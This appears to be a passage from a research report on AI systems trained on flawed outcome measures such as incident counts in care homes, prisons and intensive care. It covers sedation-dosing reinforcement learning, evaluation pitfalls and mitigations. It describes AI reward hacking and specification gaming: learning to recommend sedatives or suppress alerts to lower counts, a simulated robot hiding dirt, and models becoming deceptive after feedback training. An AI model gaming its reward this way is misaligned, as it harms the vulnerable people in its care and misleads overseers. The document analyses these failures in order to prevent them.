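Other evidence on whether misbehaviour spreads beyond the training task is mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested versions of two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, that had learned to exploit flawed rewards in coding tasks. Both scored 0% on the main test of wider misbehaviour, although they showed some bad behaviour on other tests. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama on severely wrong medical advice, its deception rate was 34.5%, compared with 22.2% after training on correct advice. After training on severely insecure code, the rate was 26.8%, almost the same as before training. Hu and colleagues supplied these bad examples, so the model hadn't discovered them by pursuing a reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026) offers an open testbed for studying how reward exploitation emerges when researchers don't supply bad examples.

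*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can make a model give other users incorrect information. In a care home, feedback from a few careless or self-interested staff might similarly influence the advice that all their colleagues receive.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites Williams and colleagues and Hu and colleagues as evidence that feedback can lead to manipulation or dishonesty, but citing their results does not replicate them. Experiments with real people are possible, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes some in the United States, Britain and India that measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques and whether participants' beliefs and decisions change. These experiments do not test what a model learns from people's ratings.

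### From chat to cameras, alerts and medication advice

None of these experiments used incident counts from a care home, ward or prison as the reward. The closest experiment is still Verhoef and Lu's, on past records of aggression. The research for this report did not include a search for others, so some may exist.

Training can reward a harm in any setting, not only chat, where the person giving feedback can't see the harm or doesn't suffer from it. In the therapy conversations, the susceptible user was also the one who got hurt. In a care home, the person giving feedback would often be a care worker, so a resident could suffer because of the worker's preferences without being gullible herself. If a system asked residents directly, acquiescence could distort their feedback too.

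What a system could learn depends on what it controls. A camera or falls sensor can't flatter anyone, but it could learn to stop sending alerts during the shifts of a night worker who dismisses most of them. A system that advises on medication could learn more dangerous behavior. Suppose one of a home's ten night workers accepts nearly every suggested sedative, while the other nine usually refuse. The system could learn to suggest sedatives mainly on her shifts, and the home's average sedative use might rise only slightly.

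The experiments are a poor guide to how quickly this would happen. Williams and colleagues sampled 160 opening situations per environment in each round. A home with 20 residents would produce as many in eight days if there were one suggestion a day for each resident, so a shortage of data wouldn't necessarily prevent the problem. But tired staff with different habits would probably give less consistent feedback than simulated users, which would slow the learning. Staff can also refuse bad advice, but this protects residents only if staff judge the advice by more than whether it keeps the evening quiet.

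Researchers could test this without risk to anyone by simulating a home in which they know how much pain each resident is in. The system would choose between a pain assessment and a sedative and be rewarded according to the incident log, and the researchers could vary how many staff readily agree to sedatives. They would then compare residents' pain across different workers' shifts and on average for the whole home.

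## Reinforcement learning on hospital sedation records

Researchers in intensive care have already trained AI systems to choose doses of sedatives and painkillers, with rewards based on a patient's reported pain or depth of sedation. The main results below come from tests on past records, not from systems in use.

Sedation in intensive care often has a medical purpose. A patient on a ventilator may need it for several days. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), too little sedation can leave her anxious and agitated, while too much can lower her blood pressure, slow her recovery and keep her on the ventilator longer.

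### How a system learns from stored records

In reinforcement learning, a system uses rewards to learn which action to take in each state. Here the state is the patient's condition, including heart rate, blood pressure and latest pain score. The actions are drug doses for the next few hours.

Letting a system test doses on patients would be dangerous, so researchers use stored records of what clinicians gave and what happened next. The system estimates the total future reward that follows each dose in each patient state, then favours doses with high estimates. If clinicians rarely gave a dose, its estimate is partly guesswork, and a system that picks the highest estimate will tend to pick doses whose reward it has overestimated.

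### Rewarding pain relief, with and without a penalty for death

*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) uses 47,144 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. Earlier studies of this kind had used at most 6,843. The system suggests hourly doses of opioids, benzodiazepines, the sedative propofol, and dexmedetomidine, a sedative that affects breathing less. A neural network summarises the stay so far, because one hour's readings don't show how the patient's condition has changed.

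The reward in hour *t* of a stay lasting *T* hours is

*r* = −*w*₁ × (1/*T*) × (reported pain / maximum pain) − *w*₂ × *D*.

*D* is 1 in the last hour if the patient died during the stay or within 30 days of discharge, and 0 otherwise. Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two policies. The reward for policy A gave death no weight (*w*₂ = 0), while the reward for policy B weighted it ten times as heavily as pain.

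With *w*₁ = 1, a patient who survives after reporting the worst possible pain throughout her stay scores −1 under either policy. A patient who reports no pain and then dies scores 0, the best possible result, under policy A and −10 under policy B.

These totals leave out the discounting used in training, where each hour further into the future counts for 1% less. At the start of a three-week stay, a death at the end counts for about 0.06, compared with about 0.2 for constant maximum pain. Early in a very long stay, even policy B's reward gives more weight to avoiding pain than to survival.

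Neither reward penalises deep sedation, and both rely on reported pain. A patient who is too drowsy to report pain may therefore score as well as one whose pain has gone. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes the related danger that a system which also chooses tests might avoid blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection.

Training penalised both policies for departing from clinicians' doses, so on average they stayed close to normal practice. They differed mainly for patients with many other illnesses. To compare them, Romero-Hernández and Camara calculated how closely the clinicians' doses agreed with each policy's suggestions in a fifth of the stays, which they had kept out of training.

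| | Policy A: pain only | Policy B: pain and death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opioids for patients with more illnesses, compared with clinicians | Higher doses | Lower doses |
| Propofol for the same patients | Lower doses | More sustained use |
| Correlation between agreement and death | +0.119 | −0.316 |
| Correlation between agreement and total reported pain | Negative | More strongly negative |

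Because both policies learned from the same records, the comparison is good evidence that the penalty for patient deaths changed the system's recommendations, but much weaker evidence that policy B would save lives. Policy A's suggestions resembled the doses clinicians already gave to patients with more illnesses. Such patients are more likely to die whatever drugs they get, so agreement with policy A could be correlated with more deaths even if its doses were harmless. Policy B's suggestions moved away from those doses as patients' illnesses increased in number, which could produce the opposite correlation.

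The pain results are also odd, because policy A was trained only to reduce pain, yet agreement with policy B had the stronger link to low pain. The agreement score may therefore reflect which patients get which drugs more than what the drugs do. Romero-Hernández and Camara call their findings preliminary and acknowledge that they show associations, not causes.

Penalising death led Policy B to rely less on opioids but more on propofol, which is a sedative, so the penalty didn't simply make the system sedate people less.

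### Too much sedation as well as too little

Earlier systems mostly aimed for a target level of sedation. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, describes six studies of propofol dosing that used the bispectral index, a measure of sedation from a brain monitor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Critical Care Pain Management with Morphine* (2019) addressed pain and also rewarded the system for stable heart rate and breathing.

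Eghbali, Alhanai and Ghassemi (2021), in *Patient-Specific Sedation Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to choose doses of propofol and the opioid fentanyl. It aims to keep patients between 3 and 4 on a seven-point sedation scale and to keep their blood pressure in a safe range, and it loses reward for larger doses. For a patient at level *S*, the sedation part of the reward is

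2 / (1 + *e*^−(*S*−3)) − 2 / (1 + *e*^−(*S*−4)) − 1.

The table compares this bounded target with an invented one-directional reward, 7 − *S*, which keeps rising as the patient gets quieter.

| Level | Patient | Bounded | One-directional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unarousable | −0.86 | 6 |
| 2 | Very sedated | −0.70 | 5 |
| 3 | Sedated | −0.54 | 4 |
| 4 | Calm and cooperative | −0.54 | 3 |
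| 5 | Agitated | −0.70 | 2 |
| 6 | Very agitated | −0.86 | 1 |
| 7 | Dangerously agitated | −0.94 | 0 |

The one-directional reward is highest when nobody can wake the patient, whereas the bounded reward is as low for that patient as for a very agitated one.

A bounded target can still be specified badly. Eghbali and colleagues describe the sedation score as close to 1 inside the target range, but their published formula never produces a value above −0.51. The blood-pressure score does approach 1, so it has much more influence on the total.

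The system also gets a reward of zero unless the patient has moved closer to the target ranges since the previous hour. It gets nothing for a patient who stays inside both ranges, but can get a positive reward for one who drifts out and returns. A system that gave substantial weight to future rewards could gain from letting patients drift out, but this one has little incentive to, because it weights the next hour's reward at a thousandth of the current hour's.

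Eghbali and colleagues estimate that patients would spend 8.7% of their stay outside the sedation range under the learned policy, compared with 17.4% under clinicians. But the estimate relies on a neural network's predictions of how patients would respond to the new doses. The predicted sedation levels seem to vary unrealistically little, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 1.04 for real patients. Everyone in the data had survived, so the system also couldn't learn which doses tend to precede a death.

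Clinicians also use target ranges. *Efficacy and safety of sivelestat sodium hydrate adjunct to remifentanil for analgesia*, a trial protocol, sets a range from −2 to +1 on another scale, where 0 is calm and alert. If a patient falls below −2, staff look for reversible causes and reduce or pause the sedative. They also look for a cause at +1, which means slightly restless. A reward based only on the range would leave out the search for causes.

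Other systems reward the absence of a complication. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium* (Lee, Chung and colleagues, 2024) used records of 2,531 intensive-care admissions in Seoul. Delirium is acute confusion, common in intensive care. The system chooses a dexmedetomidine dose every six hours. It gains 1 point if the stay ends without delirium and loses 1 if delirium occurs. It tended to recommend lower doses than clinicians gave.

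This reward could also favour sedation by the third route, removing the person from the count. A patient's record ended when prolonged deep sedation began. If the system then received its point for a stay without delirium, a deeply sedated patient would have counted as a success. Lee and colleagues don't make clear how they scored these cases.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation means estimating from past records how a new policy would have performed, without trying it on anyone. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. A patient's weight is the product, over every decision in her stay, of

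probability of her dose under the new policy / probability under clinicians.

Suppose the new policy always picks one particular dose, clinicians pick that dose half the time, and a stay has 13 decisions. Only about one patient in 8,000 will match the policy at every decision. That patient gets a weight of about 8,000, so the policy looks excellent if she happens to recover.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested such methods on treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 counted towards the estimate for a learned policy. Those patients weren't typical, as they had stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for patients overall.

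Importance sampling can make neglect look good. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' comparisons, never giving the treatments appeared to beat every other policy, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those doctors had left untreated, mostly because they were less ill. For a similar reason, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoids off-policy evaluation of its sepsis system.

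Rarely used treatments also cause problems during learning. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records contained almost no examples of these patients being left untreated, so the system had no data showing that this would be worse.

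Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a separate model to predict the new policy's total reward. It uses more of the data but relies on the model's predictions for doses that patients didn't receive. Lee and colleagues tried both methods on their delirium system, with opposite results:

| Seoul records | Learned policy | Clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.390 | −0.051 |
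| Importance sampling | −0.475 | 0.283 |

The importance-sampling estimate for the learned policy is almost worthless because its effective sample size is about three admissions and its margin of error extends above 1, the highest possible score.

We can roughly check the clinicians' scores against what happened to their patients. Delirium occurred in 810 admissions and not in the other 1,721. Scoring each admission −1 with delirium and +1 without gives an average of 0.36, or a little less after discounting. Importance sampling gives the clinicians a score close to that, but fitted Q-evaluation gives them one that is far too low. At least part of the learned policy's apparent advantage could therefore come from underrating the clinicians. Lee and colleagues say their system needs evaluation on larger datasets before any prospective study.

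Unmeasured severity can mislead either method. If a doctor gives more sedative because a patient looks frightened, and nobody records the fear, the analysis may wrongly attribute what follows to the sedative. Severity can also distort the reward, even when it is recorded. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used 44,894 patients' records to study a system that chose drugs after a stroke. One version appeared to beat doctors by 0.0101, a small but statistically significant amount. After Rhee adjusted the reward for how ill patients were initially, the advantage fell to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. Policy B's penalty for patient deaths had no such adjustment.

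Instead of using these methods, some researchers check whether patients did better when their doctors agreed with the system. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Patients whose doses were closest to the recommendation died least often, but the plots looked much the same for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Patients who need little treatment get small doses and usually survive, so even a policy of giving nothing looks effective on this test. Romero-Hernández and Camara's agreement score has the same weakness.

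A system that stays close to clinicians' doses will also copy their habits. An audit abstract from Leeds in *ESICM LIVES 2016* notes that patients who are more awake create more work for staff. If staff sometimes sedated patients more deeply for that reason, the system could learn to do the same, even if it wasn't rewarded for saving work.

### From intensive care to a care home or cell

None of these studies reports a prospective test, in which clinicians use the system's advice on new patients and researchers follow the results. Lee and colleagues say they plan one, and Romero-Hernández and Camara list such tests as future work. Prospective tests may exist in other settings, such as surgical anaesthesia, where sedation is deeper but much shorter.

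The evidence applies only partly to other institutions. A ventilated patient may need sedation to get through treatment safely, so it makes sense to look for the right level. Quiet in a care home or a cell isn't a treatment goal in itself. A home that set a sedation target for a resident with no medical need for sedation would be planning chemical restraint, even if it chose the upper and lower limits carefully.

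Setting a target range for the incident count wouldn't solve this. Suppose a home rewarded its system for keeping the recorded outbursts of the woman with the bad hip between one and five a month. The system could recommend sedating her most evenings and leaving her to shout on the others, and her hip would still hurt every evening.

The problems with evaluation could be worse in a care home. Intensive-care staff record a patient's condition around the clock, while a care home may have only a few notes a day, so researchers would find it harder to adjust for how distressed each resident was before sedation. Without that adjustment, sedatives could seem to either cause or cure distress, much as the prison figures could mislead about lockdowns.

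## Which outcome measures can bear optimisation

Behaviour analysts, who study how consequences change what people do, have a rule called the dead man's test: if a dead man can do it, it isn't behaviour. A teacher who wants a boy to stop hitting other children might set him the goal "doesn't hit anyone", but a dead man would meet that goal. "Takes turns in a game" is a better goal because the boy has to do something.

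Behaviour analysts usually credit the dead man's test to the American psychologist Ogden Lindsley. *From technical jargon to plain English for application* (Lindsley, 1991) describes the everyday words and simple tests that he and his colleagues needed when they took their methods into practical settings. The test was already well known by then, since other behaviour analysts were arguing about it in a newsletter that year.

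Behaviour modification researchers sometimes chose goals that a dead man could meet. *Current behavior modification in the classroom* (Winett and Winkler, 1972) reviewed one journal's papers and found that they consistently defined bad behaviour as whatever interfered with order and quiet. A critic replied that Winett and Winkler had generalised too far from 14 articles. LaVigna and Willis (2005) describe a later move away from punishment and towards improving quality of life and checking that treatment goals are acceptable.

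The test can be adapted for an AI system in care or custody. A measure shouldn't be the whole reward if an unconscious person, or someone alone in a locked room, would score perfectly on it. A count of recorded incidents fails in both cases, while some measures fail in only one. A man locked in his room may need no sedatives, and a heavily sedated man needs no restraint. A developer who counted both sedatives and restraint would detect one being substituted for the other, but a man who stays in his chair because he is afraid of the staff would still score perfectly.

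Quiet behaviour can fail the test without being bad. Richard Malott had used the test to argue that a method for calming children at the dentist was punishment. The children earned short breaks from treatment by lying still and quiet, which a dead child could do. Keith Allen and Raymond Miltenberger replied in *Burying the Dead Man's Test*, a 1991 piece in The ABA Newsletter. They accepted that the test helps students, but argued that lying still takes continuous effort, which instruments could detect, and that many people sitting and thinking would fail the test too. An incident log is a poor reward because it can be equally empty for a resident listening to the radio and a resident on a sedative.

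A measure can pass the test and still be easy to game. Satisfaction with how a prison handled a complaint passes, because a dead man can't be satisfied. But a manager can press people to say they are satisfied, or discourage the complaints that are hardest to resolve.

### Four further questions

Four more questions help to find weaknesses that the dead man's test misses:

- **Routes:** can the score improve because staff removed a cause of distress, suppressed the behaviour, moved the person out of the count or didn't record the event?
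- **Recorder:** who records it, and do they gain from a good score?
- **Coverage:** does a person still count after an exclusion or transfer, or if they say nothing?
- **Timing:** would harm appear soon enough for someone to correct the system?

Removing a cause of distress can improve most of the measures below, so the table lists only the ways to improve them that harm people or do nothing for them. Lower is better for the first seven measures, except time out of cell or room.

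| Measure | Dead man's test | Harmful or empty ways to improve it | Who records it | Whom it can miss | Would harm appear in time? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded incidents | Fails | Sedate, confine, transfer, don't record | Staff | People who have moved or are too drowsy to act | No, harm can look like success |
| Complaints | Fails | Frighten people, transfer them, don't log complaints | Managers | People who are silent or afraid | Rarely |
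| Alarms | Fails | Sedate, confine, switch off sensors | Sensors | People out of range | No, harm can look like success |
| Sedative doses | Fails for a locked-up person | Confine, use an uncounted drug, add an exempt diagnosis | Staff or pharmacies | People with an exempt diagnosis | Extra doses would, confinement wouldn't |
| Restraint hours | Fails for a sedated person | Sedate, threaten, don't record | The staff who restrain people | People who have moved | Extra restraint would, sedation wouldn't |
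| Injuries found by independent examination | Fails | Keep people in bed, transfer them before the examination | Outside clinicians | People who have moved | Injuries would at the next examination, fear wouldn't |
| Time out of cell or room | Fails for a sedated person | Wheel drowsy people into a lounge, unlock doors but offer nothing to do | Staff or door sensors | People whose short hours disappear in an average | Confinement would within a day, sedation wouldn't |
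| Contact time | Fails | Spend it with undemanding people, count unkind contact | Staff or sensors | People whom staff avoid, if the home reports an average | Neglect would, unkindness wouldn't |
| Complaints resolved to the complainant's satisfaction | Passes | Press people to say they are satisfied, discourage difficult complaints | Managers, or outsiders who ask | People who never complained | After weeks or months |
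| Observed wellbeing | Passes | Put on activities for the observer, transfer unhappy people | Trained observers | People who stay in their rooms | At the next observation |
| Self-reported quality of life | Passes | Coach or frighten people, leave out those who can't answer | Interviewers | People who can't answer | At the next survey |

None of the eleven measures is safe to optimise alone. Injuries found by an outside clinician fail the dead man's test, yet they are among the most useful measures in the table because a home can't easily persuade the clinician to overlook a broken wrist. They work well as part of a larger reward but poorly as the only one. Complaints resolved to the complainant's satisfaction pass the test, but they leave out everyone who was too frightened to complain.

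For several measures, it is also unclear whether an increase is good or bad. In a blog post for The Washington Post, the law professor Alexander Volokh gives the example of drug tests that prison staff order on suspicion. More tests could mean more drug use or stricter staff, and the prison controls how strict its staff are. Sedative doses have a similar problem, since a dose of zero is wrong for someone who needs the drug. A target range, as in the intensive-care systems described earlier, would help only if a clinician set it for each person.

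Volokh (2014), in *Prison Accountability and Performance Measures*, prefers outcomes, such as prisoners' health, to outputs, such as doctor visits, which might be make-work. His blog post adds that the distinction depends on what people value. An hour of contact is an outcome if company matters in itself to a lonely resident, but an output if it matters only because it prevents falls.

### Measures of wellbeing and prison life

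Dementia Care Mapping began at the University of Bradford. A trained observer watches several people with dementia in a shared room for hours and notes every five minutes what each person is doing. The observer also scores mood and engagement as −5, −3, −1, +1, +3 or +5. Researchers check the method by having two observers score the same people at the same time, and by comparing the results with other measures of quality of life.

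Suppose an observer watches a woman for six hours, divided into 72 five-minute intervals. Her hip hurts for 24 of them, which score −3, and the other 48 score +1. Her average is (48 − 72)/72, or about −0.3. The next week, a sedative makes her sleep through the 24 painful intervals. If the average leaves out sleep, it rises to +1, although nobody has treated her hip. The observer's notes on her activity would still show two hours of sleep, so a developer who used the average would need to check sleep as well.

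Observers generally stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms to protect privacy, so they would miss staff lifting a woman with a bad hip into bed. A system could also learn to schedule group singing for the hours when an observer visits. Unannounced visits at varied times would make that harder.

The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit, developed at the University of Kent, covers eight areas of life:

- control over daily life
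- personal cleanliness and comfort
- food and drink
- personal safety
- social participation
- occupation
- a clean and comfortable place to live
- dignity

Each area has four levels, from an ideal state to high unmet need, weighted by how much members of the public value them. Researchers have found that the scores relate as expected to other measures of quality of life and need. For residents who can't answer, the care-home version combines observation with interviews of staff and relatives.

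An unconscious resident could get the best rating for cleanliness, safety and accommodation, but not for control, social participation or occupation. A total score can therefore hide the effect of sedation if the first three ratings improve enough. Reporting the eight areas separately would show that effect.

The toolkit can also estimate how much difference care makes by comparing a person's present life with what it would probably be like without services. This is fairer to homes whose residents need a lot of help, but the life without services is hypothetical. Suppose that, on a simplified score out of 24, a resident scores 16 now and would score 6 without care, a gain of 10. An assessor who wants the home to look good can lower the second score to 3, which raises the gain to 13 without any change in the resident's life.

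Measuring the Quality of Prison Life is a questionnaire that the criminologist Alison Liebling developed with colleagues at Cambridge. They began by asking prisoners and staff what mattered most to them in prison. Prisoners rate how far they agree with statements about topics such as respect, fairness, safety, relationships with staff and distress. Researchers have grouped the statements statistically and compared the results with other evidence about prisons, including suicide rates.

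A prison climate questionnaire that the psychologist Rudolph Moos developed in the late 1960s shows why that checking is necessary. It had nine parts, such as "Involvement" and "Support". According to Volokh's post for The Washington Post, critics said they did not know what the scores indicated, and reviewers eventually judged that the scale was not acceptably valid. An AI system rewarded for raising those scores could have done so without anyone knowing what had improved.

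A good questionnaire can give a misleading result if someone influences who fills it in or how they answer. Suppose 100 prisoners give their prison an average of 3 out of 5, and the ten unhappiest average 1.5. If the prison transfers those ten before the survey, the average rises to (300 − 15)/90, or about 3.2. Officers could also hint that everyone will lose privileges if the result is bad. Outsiders should therefore draw the sample from an earlier list of prisoners and follow up those who have since moved, including people in segregation.

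These measures are better candidates than an incident count because they require some sign that a person's life is good. But researchers designed them to describe or improve institutions, not to train software. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressures and interventions it will guide. For Dementia Care Mapping, this would mean rewarding some homes for their scores and checking whether other, unrewarded signs of wellbeing also improved.

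Some measures should stay more reliable under optimisation than others, depending largely on how likely very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that stronger optimisation can stay useful if extreme values of the goal are more likely than extreme errors in the measure. A clinician examining someone for broken bones can make mistakes, but they are usually smaller than the errors in an incident log.

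### Would harm appear in time?

A system that updates every night could change its policy hundreds of times between two yearly surveys. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, proposes two checks that developers can run during training. One is to measure the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a recent period. The correlation should stay near 1, and a drift towards zero or below is a warning.

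The other check, called the regret gap, compares how much each has improved since the start:

regret gap = gain in proxy − *α* × gain in true reward.

The developer estimates *α* from the first tenth of training, assuming that incidents fall as wellbeing rises during that period. If each extra point of wellbeing went with two fewer incidents, *α* is 2. If incidents later fall by 6 while wellbeing rises by 1, the gap is 6 − 2 × 1 = 4, because the rise in wellbeing accounts for only two of the six fewer incidents. If wellbeing instead falls by 1, the gap is 8.

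In a care home, both checks would need frequent, trustworthy measurements of wellbeing, which are expensive. The second also depends on the system making sound recommendations at the start. If it recommended sedatives from the first evening, the developer would estimate *α* from data that sedation had already distorted.

### Repairing the reward

One position is that developers should keep incident counts in the reward but add balancing measures, much as the Safewards trial counted containment alongside conflict.

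A developer can add a balancing measure, such as sedative use, to the reward either as a term in a weighted sum or as a limit. Under a weighted sum, the system may still recommend a sedative dose if it prevents enough incidents. A limit prevents this by giving no reward for a fall in incidents when sedative use has risen, but it can also penalise a home for admitting someone who needs the drug.

Adding more balancing measures catches more kinds of harm but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a home makes a real improvement, and each of five balancing measures has an independent 10% chance of looking worse by luck. The home passes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Developers could tolerate small declines in each measure, but then a system could also cause small harms without failing any of them.

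The same people shouldn't record both the incident count and the balancing measures. A care worker who leaves an outburst out of the notes can also leave out the extra dose of medication. Pharmacy records and outside examinations are more useful than another form filled in by the same worker.

### Monitoring without rewarding

People who hold the second position would keep counting incidents but never reward a system for lowering the count. Someone would investigate a sudden rise or fall. The count would remain more informative because staff and software would gain less from changing it.

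It is hard to stop incident counts from acting as a reward, because a manager who chooses products by their incident figures rewards those with low counts. To prevent this, managers would have to choose products on other evidence, and inspectors would have to treat an unexplained fall in incidents as seriously as an unexplained rise.

The system still needs something to learn from. Observed wellbeing would be better than staff approval, but it costs more to measure and can be measured less often. Some systems might therefore have to learn slowly or not at all, which people who hold this position may find acceptable.

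### Keeping incidents in the reward

The third position is that institutions neglect serious harm unless someone rewards them for preventing it. Averages can hide such harm. If one of 100 surveyed prisoners is badly beaten and his rating drops from 3 to 1, the prison's average falls by only 0.02, while an assault count would go from zero to one.

Volokh makes the best-developed case for paying for results, though he writes about companies that run prisons, not about AI. He accepts that contractors may choose easy goals, neglect what nobody measures, avoid difficult prisoners or falsify figures. To address this, he proposes that corrections departments set the measures, contractors have no say over which prisoners they get, and governments invest in monitoring and disclosure. He also suggests tying only part of the payment to results, to limit contractors' financial risk. He argues that the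 scheme need only improve on the status quo.

A developer can stop an AI system from influencing transfers, much as Volokh would stop contractors from choosing prisoners. But partial payment has no obvious equivalent for AI, since shrinking a reward doesn't change which action scores highest.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in its model, that a sufficiently capable system maximising an imperfect reward will cause a catastrophe unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. It also proves that some imperfect rewards can improve on current performance if the system's capabilities are limited enough. The second result supports the third position for a weak system with few options, but it doesn't show that an incident count is one of these useful rewards or how weak the system must be.

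### Evidence that would separate the positions

The evidence from American nursing homes partly supports each position. Antipsychotic use did fall, which is a reason to reward homes for reducing a neglected harm. The false diagnoses are a reason to use the measure only for monitoring. The later checks against claims support repairing the measure, although they came more than a decade after publication began.

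A trial could compare the positions by randomly assigning homes to one of three versions of the same advisory system. One version would learn from incidents alone, another from incidents with balancing measures, and a third from observed wellbeing, with incidents used only for monitoring. Outside researchers would measure pain, alertness and serious injuries in every home. At least one of these measures should stay out of every reward and the managers' reports, so that nobody has a reason to game it.

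If homes with balancing measures had fewer incidents and did no worse on the hidden measure, that would support repairing the reward. If they did worse on the hidden measure, that would strengthen the case for monitoring alone. More serious injuries in the monitoring-only homes would support keeping incidents in the reward. Researchers would need to test the versions in simulation first and stop the trial if residents came to harm.

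The last comparison is difficult because serious injuries are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 5% of residents to 4%, researchers would need about 6,700 residents in each group, and even more because residents of the same home tend to have similar risks. The English falls trial had 1,657 in total. Pain and alertness vary more between ordinary days, so a smaller trial could detect changes in them. Researchers may therefore find evidence against a bad reward sooner than evidence that leaving incidents out leads to deaths.

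Some outcome measures may be more suitable for optimisation than others. Hospital-confirmed fractures are bad in themselves and hard to hide, so there is a reasonable case for including them in a reward, provided someone also checks how much residents move. The case is much weaker for shouting, complaints and call bells, because people use them to ask for help.

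## Ways to limit suppression when a system learns from outcomes

Even if a nursing home's advisory system learns from flawed incident counts, its developer can change how it learns, and a regulator can change who keeps and checks the records. Researchers have tested the learning methods below in simulations and on artificial tasks, but not in wards, care homes or prisons. The evidence on audits and penalties comes from human institutions.

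### Limits on restrictive actions

The right penalty for each use of a sedative can differ from ward to ward. On a quiet ward, a patient might have 4 incidents if staff treated the cause of his distress and 1 if they sedated him. With one point deducted per incident, treatment scores higher only if the penalty is more than 3. On a busier ward, where treatment would leave 8 incidents and sedation still 1, the penalty must be more than 7. A penalty of 5, chosen after a trial on the quieter ward, would lead the system to recommend sedation on the busier one.

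Constrained reinforcement learning sets a limit instead. The developer defines a cost, such as 1 for each sedated patient, and searches for the policy π that solves

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*(π) is the expected total reward, *J*_C(π) the expected total cost and *d* the limit. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual way to solve this, which is to rewrite it as

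max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of *J*(π) − λ(*J*_C(π) − *d*).

Training alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, which tends to rise while sedation is over the limit and fall while it is under. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) interprets λ as the "price" of violating the constraint. Sedation therefore still carries a penalty, but training finds the penalty that keeps sedation within the limit. If the limit were one distressed patient in ten, λ would settle at 3 on the quieter ward and 7 on the busier one.

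On both wards, though, the system would sedate one patient in ten, the most the limit allows, because sedation still lowers the incident count and the formula doesn't include who needs the drug. On a ward of 20, that could mean sedating the same two patients every day. Each patient should therefore have their own limit, and a clinician should set it at zero for anyone with no medical need for sedation.

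Another problem is that λ rises only after the system has broken the limit, so some patients would be sedated too often while it learned. Developers could do this part of the training in simulation, or block the software from suggesting a sedative that a doctor hasn't approved for that person. Neither measure would stop staff from giving a sedative the software hadn't suggested.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a simple related method, which uses a fixed penalty, on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. A sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so the reward rises whether the robot picks up dirt or covers it with a rug. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered two squares and took nothing to the bin. Trained with an added penalty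 for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end, it covered none and delivered two of the four loads. The sensor score was 23 out of 24 in both cases.

The penalised robot also finished still holding one load, so the penalty hadn't removed every way of fooling the sensor. The figures for the unpenalised robot are slightly inconsistent. A score of 23 means that three squares had stopped looking dirty, but Osei's check of the totals lists two.

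Osei proves that, in this grid, the sensor's gain always equals deliveries plus penalised events. If a developer capped penalised events at *K*, deliveries would fall short of the sensor's gain by at most *K*. Osei didn't test such a cap. The proof works because the designer knew every way to make dirt disappear from the sensor. On a ward, someone would have to count every time staff lowered the incident count by sedating, isolating or moving a patient, or by leaving an event out of the log.

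### No credit for drowsiness or fear

Another approach is to give the system no credit for results it gets by changing something it shouldn't. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. On a ward, a patient's alertness, fear of staff and willingness to complain would all qualify.

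Their path-specific objective scores an action *a* as

*U*(*a*, *Z*_default),

the total reward if the system took action *a* but the delicate part, *Z*, developed as it would have under some default action. Suppose the woman with the bad hip has 30 outbursts a month if staff do nothing, 3 on a sedative and 12 with pain treatment. The sedative works only by making her drowsy. If she had somehow taken it and stayed alert, she would still have shouted 30 times, so it gets no credit. Pain treatment gets credit for all 18 outbursts it prevents, provided that it works through her hip and not by making her drowsy.

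The same method could be used when fear reduces reporting. In the earlier example, residents who had reported 40 of 100 harmful events reported only 10 after staff retaliated against one of them. The objective would score the home as if residents still reported 40% of events, so the system would gain nothing by frightening them. But the developer would need to know that there were still 100 events.

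Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tried the objective in two simulations. In one, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. An agent earns 10 points for reaching the ice cream by that path, or 1 point for going the long way round. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. When the researchers treated the person's position as delicate, the agent went the long way, but if a random action knocked the person into the river, it took the short path. Similarly, a ward system might never sedate a patient to keep the incident count low, yet recommend fewer checks on patients whom staff had already sedated.

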